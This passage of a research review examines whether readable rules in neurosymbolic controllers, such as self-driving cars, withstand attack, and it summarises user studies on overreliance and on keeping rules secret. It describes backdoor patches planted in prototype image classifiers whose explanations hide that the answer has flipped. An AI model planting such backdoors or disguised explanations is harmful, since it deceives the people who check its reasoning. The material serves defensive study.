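Exchangeability can fail even without an attacker. A new control policy leads a robot into different situations from those in the calibration data, and Scarbro and Mangal note that this can invalidate a conformal guarantee. Their intervals avoid this problem because they record a separate error rate for each true state. But neither the conformal guarantee nor the intervals cover error rates that change by more than the data allow for, as they do when an attack on the detector succeeds. COLEP's guarantee still holds under attack because its calibration accounts for the attack, but only for attacks up to the stated length.

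A conformal shield can also be very cautious. In a comparison on the runway task, it failed in 12.5% of runs at the setting with the fewest failures, but got stuck in 85.5%. The interval shield failed in 32% of runs and got stuck in 46%.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing such assumptions into a contract between the network and the symbolic program. A contract for the distance camera could state that, in daylight and with a clean lens, the error is at most 2 metres in 90% of scenes. The bound could also vary with the situation and be wider at long range, for example. When the assumptions fail, the detector should report "unknown" and give the reason.

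Zheng and colleagues stress that such a contract isn't itself a guarantee. But it makes the security assumption explicit, because someone has to state either that nobody is tampering with the light reaching the camera or how much tampering the bound allows. A condition such as daylight is easy to check, but a well-designed attack may leave no sign that the contract no longer applies. The contract also has to specify how the program handles "unknown", because treating it as false can be dangerous.

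### The embedding gap

A safety requirement is usually about the world, such as "brake if an obstacle is within 15 metres", but a proof about a network is about the numbers that enter and leave it. Daggitt and colleagues (2024) call this mismatch the embedding gap and designed a language, Vehicle, to bridge it.

With a simple sensor, the gap is a matter of bookkeeping. Suppose a network receives the measured distance divided by 100, so that 15 metres becomes 0.15. The requirement then becomes a property that a tool can check:

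if the input is below 0.15, the score for braking exceeds the score for driving on

Suppose an engineer retrains the network with distances divided by 50 and proves the same property again. The new proof is correct, but 0.15 now stands for 7.5 metres, so the proof no longer covers obstacles between 7.5 and 15 metres away. Neither this proof nor a separate proof about the rules would reveal the mistake.

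According to Manginas and colleagues, Vehicle lets developers state a property in one language and use it both to train the network and to verify it. A compiler combines the networks, the surrounding program and the property into a single logical problem and passes it to Marabou. The answers are exact, but Vehicle has difficulty with large networks because Marabou does. They add that Vehicle can't verify systems that reason with probabilities, which is why they developed their own method.

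Images make the gap much wider, because no formula converts "a pedestrian is ahead" into a condition on pixel values. One substitute is to choose photographs of pedestrians and prove that small changes to them have no effect. Such a proof doesn't cover a new pedestrian, whose photograph differs from all the chosen ones by far more than the permitted change.

The other substitute is to let a network define the symbol, as Manginas and colleagues did in their driving test. The rule "stop at red lights" then becomes "stop whenever the detector reports a red light", which doesn't help if the detector misses the light.

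## Does a readable policy give a false sense of security?

A readable policy gives a false sense of security if it raises people's confidence in a controller more than it raises the controller's resistance to attack. Suppose the maker of the car with one rule publishes `go ← green_light ∧ ¬obstacle_ahead` and invites anyone to check it. Publishing the rule shows only that people can read it, but a buyer might also conclude that its symbols are accurate and that the car withstands attack.

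| Claim | What would support it | How the car could still hit someone |
|---|---|---|
| People can read the rules | the rules themselves | the detector misses a pedestrian, and the rules say go |
| The symbols are true | tests of each concept on labelled images from ordinary driving | an attacker alters the image |
| The system withstands attack | attack tests or proofs that cover the whole chain, for a stated attacker | an attacker does something outside the stated limits |

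A system can have readable rules, correct concepts or robustness to perturbation without having the other two. The detector that swapped pedestrians and red lights fed false symbols to readable rules. Sinha and colleagues' models had learned the right concepts but lost many of them under small perturbations. Rasheed and colleagues' most robust bird classifier had no readable concepts after adversarial training.

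### Why readability might mislead

After an attack, the car's log can correctly record what the program did but contain false information about the road. An investigator who has only the log can't distinguish it from the log of an ordinary trip.

Readable names may add to the false sense of security. An engineer who sees that output 17 of a network is 0.03 has to ask what that output measures, but may not ask when the output is shown as `obstacle_ahead = false`, because the meaning seems clear from the name.

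Plausible concepts can even misrepresent the network they come from. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) studied methods that search a trained classifier's internal activations for concepts people can recognise. They rebuilt the activations from the extracted concepts alone and checked whether the classifier still gave the same answers. With one earlier method, accuracy on pictures of trains fell from 100% to 40%, so the concepts had left out much of what the classifier used. A neurosymbolic controller avoids this fault if its program reads only the named predicates, but those predicates can still be false about the world.

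Attackers can also read published rules. An attacker who reads the car's rule can see that hiding an obstacle has an effect at a green light but not at a red one.

### Birds explained by car parts

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, attacked prototype networks, a type of image classifier that many researchers consider readable by design. These networks compare parts of a picture with stored parts of training pictures, called prototypes, and explain their answers by displaying the matches, for instance a bird's eye next to a similar eye from a known species.

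The network doesn't compare the pictures people see. It converts each image part into a list of numbers z, and holds another list θ for each prototype. In ProtoViT, one of the networks in the study, the similarity of two patches is

similarity = (θ · z) / (‖θ‖ ‖z‖)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. A prototype can consist of up to four patches, so the highest total is 4.

Baniecki and Biecek trained ProtoViT to recognise bird species. They then replaced each prototype's list with the closest list they could find among photographs of cars, and retrained the final layer, which weighs the matches. An attacker would need full access to the model to do this. The table shows the percentage of bird pictures that each of three versions of the network classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

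| Network inside ProtoViT | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

Choosing the closest lists mattered. When the researchers simply used car pictures in the training stage that sets the prototypes, accuracy averaged about 9 points lower than with the attack.

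One manipulated network recognised a seabird, the least auklet, mainly because its eye matched a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Another match paired black wings with black car doors. Baniecki and Biecek warn that such interpretations are "only a biased approximation" of what the network has learned. People who see two patches side by side look for a resemblance that justifies the match, and often find one. The researchers call this visual confirmation bias, and they think it also occurs when the prototypes are birds and the matches look sensible.

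The car version is a weak attack because anyone who saw the full source pictures would notice the cars. Prototypes from other bird species would be much harder to spot. Neither version is meant to make the network misidentify birds. The experiment is more useful for showing that a network can be nearly as accurate with absurd explanations as with sensible ones, which means a sensible-looking explanation is weak evidence of how the network works.

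The second attack did change the answers. Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Net, another prototype network, to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal, and planted backdoors in it. They intended one of four small patches, placed in any corner of the picture, to reverse the answer.

In the "disguising" version, training also rewarded the network for representing a patched picture much as the original network represented the unpatched one, so the explanation hardly changes even though the answer does. The "red herring" version dropped this reward, so the explanation could show new evidence for the false answer. The ranges below cover three network types.

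| Backdoor | Skin lesions: answers changed | X-rays: answers changed | Accuracy lost without the patch, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising | 82–91% | 75–84% | 0.1–5.3 points |
| Red herring | 89–97% | 78–96% | 0–6.4 points |

In the examples Baniecki and Biecek show, the explanation usually didn't highlight the patch, but in some failed attacks it did. Inspecting all the prototypes in advance would not expose the backdoor, because the pictures illustrating them contain no patches. They did not test whether doctors would notice anything wrong.

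They argue that concept bottleneck models would resist these manipulations, but they didn't attack one. Their first reason is that such a model learns its concepts from labels, so training has no step at which an attacker could swap in car parts. But PIP-Net has no such step either, and the backdoors still worked on it. Their other reason is that people can compare a named concept with the picture. For example, a doctor might notice that the model had reported an irregular border on a mole with a smooth one.

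That protection requires someone to compare each predicate with the road, which nobody does while a car's controller is continuously choosing actions. There is also evidence that concept layers can fail in similar ways. Sinha and colleagues falsified a bottleneck's concepts without changing its answer, and Corallo and colleagues' backdoor made DeepProbLog's detector output false digits. Baniecki and Biecek themselves call for research on backdoors in concept bottleneck models, which they said nobody had yet studied.

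### Do people notice wrong concepts?

Baniecki and Biecek cite *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) as evidence of confirmation bias. *HIVE* tested four kinds of visual explanation, two of them from prototype networks, on nearly 1,000 people. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong answers convincing. In another task, they had to pick the correct answer for a picture from four options, each with its own explanation. The researchers removed the class names so that participants had to use the explanations. Participants scored as low as 40%, compared with 25% for guessing.

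The exact figures for prototype networks are open to doubt. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asked people to rate vague qualities on a fine-grained scale, which they do inconsistently. HIVE also hid the similarity scores that the networks use.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested named concepts, which are closer to a controller's predicates. They asked 363 people to judge whether emails were fraudulent, and 342 others to distinguish two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items, and the model got eight of them right. The model used six concepts per task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Some participants could switch concepts on or off and see whether the model's answer changed.

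| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no help | 76% | 73% |
| Accuracy with the model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Accuracy with the answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Accuracy with concepts people could change | 83% | 83% |
| Wrong concepts that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right concepts that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| People who never changed a concept | 36% | 35% |

The instructions asked participants to correct any concepts they disagreed with. Participants changed wrong concepts more often than right ones but left most of the wrong ones alone, partly because some people never changed anything. If those people saw as many wrong concepts as everyone else, the remaining participants corrected about half of the wrong bird concepts and a third of the wrong email concepts. The email figure is less reliable because the concepts are subjective. Two of the researchers,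 labelling the emails independently, agreed on only 74% of the concepts, compared with 90% for the birds.

In the study, participants who saw the model's named concepts didn't report significantly more trust in it than those who saw only its answer. Participants who had changed at least one concept were slightly less inclined to think the model could outperform a novice. When the model misjudged an email, people who saw its concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer.

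Expertise may not prevent overreliance. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues gave 12 dermatology specialists and trainees a concept bottleneck model that was right on seven of ten skin images. The experts agreed with the model's original answer 82% of the time when they left its concepts unchanged, and 66% of the time when they changed one. Furby and colleagues conclude that working with the concepts helped the experts calibrate their trust. But experts who already doubted an answer had more reason to change a concept, and only 32 of the 120 judgements involved a change.

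In a second experiment, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. Players who changed concepts agreed with the model more often, 87% of the time compared with 77%, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. Furby and colleagues suggest that some of this trust was misplaced.

Reading the rules can also distract people from a mistake. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people also saw the model's formula. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

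In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected this error less than people who didn't. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overwhelmed them. In the fourth experiment, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared. A controller could similarly flag unusual combinations of predicates, but it would be unlikely to flag "green light, no obstacle" because that combination is so ordinary.

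The study closest to driving is *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024), which showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car that explained its actions. The car drove correctly in every video the researchers analysed, but some of its explanations were false. It might say it was braking for a cyclist when a pedestrian was crossing, or merging right when it was actually slowing down.

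| Explanation | Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | Would rely on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.2 | 37% |
| Wrong reason | 3.7 | 24% |
| Wrong action and wrong reason | 2.8 | 16% |

People clearly reacted to false symbols, and even rated identical driving as worse. But they could see the road, and each person watched the same scene with all three explanations, which made the errors easier to spot. In an attack that affects the car's behaviour, the explanation would match the driving; for example, the car would report a clear road and drive on.

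None of these five studies involved people supervising a controller that acted on logical rules, and none included an attacker. They show that people can miss wrong concepts even with time to examine them, but they don't show whether a readable log would make a safety driver more or less alert.

### What readable rules give a defender

The case for readable rules is that they let engineers do things that are difficult with a black box, such as finding the decisive predicates before the system goes into use. Delfosse and colleagues' decision tree revealed that their *Pong* agent relied on the opponent's paddle, and Corallo and colleagues' reachability measure can serve a similar purpose before training.

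This becomes harder as the rules multiply. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, people shown an eight-term formula were worse at predicting the model's output than people shown a two-term formula or no formula. A person may understand every line of a driving program with 21 predicates and still need software to find the decisive predicates.

Once engineers know which predicates are decisive, they can add a second sensor for those. They can also prove that the rules have certain properties for every combination of true and false predicates. Such proofs rule out mistakes in the logic, which leaves the detector as the main thing to test.

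Readable predicates also help locate a fault afterwards. For the two Waymos that did not respond to a green light, a log of predicates, together with the camera images, could show whether the detector or the rules were at fault. A log is less useful if an attack has also corrupted the recorded sensor data. In Yahia and colleagues' mirror tests, the cone was missing from the LiDAR data, so an investigator who compared the log with those data would find no conflict, though a camera image might show the cone.

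Defenders of readable rules can point out that black boxes have fragile perception too. In Corallo and colleagues' driving task, the visible patch produced "forward" about as often with the ordinary network as with DeepProbLog. Replacing the rules with a network would not have helped there, and it would have removed the named facts that engineers could check against another sensor. Rules did worse in other comparisons, where Scallop lost more accuracy under attack than the ordinary network on several tasks. But the vulnerability of black boxes is no reason to be confident in a readable system.

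All these benefits depend on someone testing and improving the car's perception. If a maker publishes its rules but never tests the detector or adds a sensor, buyers may feel safer in a car that is as easy to attack as before.

### Should the rules be secret?

Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography, is that a system should remain secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key works as a secret because its owner can replace it quickly. A car's rules are poor secrets because every car of the same model may share them, changing them requires new safety tests, and traffic law makes many of them easy to guess.

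Companies may have commercial reasons to keep their models secret. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, consider a lender that has to explain each refusal but doesn't want competitors to copy its model. A competitor can submit invented applications, collect the answers and train a copy on them. Explanations speed this up, because each one can reveal the answer for a whole group of applicants.

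Their method, FaithfulDefense, adds true but unnecessary conditions to the rule that led to the refusal. It solves

minimise the number of training cases that satisfy R and E, with |E| ≤ l

where R is the set of conditions in the original rule, E the set of added conditions, and l the most that the lender is willing to add. All the added conditions must be true of the applicant. Suppose the rule refuses anyone with an income below 5,000, which applies to 300 past applicants, and only 40 of them are aged 20 or under. If the lender tells a 19-year-old "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under", the explanation reveals the answer for 40 of those cases instead of 300.

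Zhong and colleagues tested this on three credit datasets, with up to three added conditions and an attacker who could submit 2,000 applications. The longer explanations revealed fewer of the refused cases than the original rules or rules with randomly chosen additions, under all three strategies the attacker used to choose applications. This usually made the attacker's copy less accurate on two datasets, but the benefit was less clear on the third. In some tests, the attacker did little better with these explanations than with none.

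These explanations are completely faithful in the sense that the model would refuse everyone who fits one. With LIME, a popular method that only approximates a model's reasoning, between 3% and 20% of the applicants the model would have accepted fitted an explanation for refusal. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough queries can copy a model even without explanations, so their method can only slow the copying down.

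But with the longer explanation, the 19-year-old can't tell that age made no difference, and might wait two years before applying again. In a controller, the equivalent would be a log entry such as "light green, no obstacle, road dry, speed below 50". This would make it harder for both attackers and crash investigators to identify the decisive predicates. A maker could give investigators the full rules and the public only the longer explanations, but that would reduce public scrutiny.

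Secrecy can still provide some extra protection. Melacci and colleagues' consistency check, for example, worked best against attackers who didn't know its rules. But Nodari's event-based blinding shows that an attacker can do a lot of damage after only watching the detected events.

It would therefore be prudent to test a controller against an attacker who has read its rules, even if the maker intends to keep them private. Publishing the rules helps an attacker most when a decisive predicate is hard to guess, such as one involving the opponent's paddle in *Pong*. But a designer who reads the rules first can find such a predicate and retrain the agent without it, as Delfosse and colleagues did.
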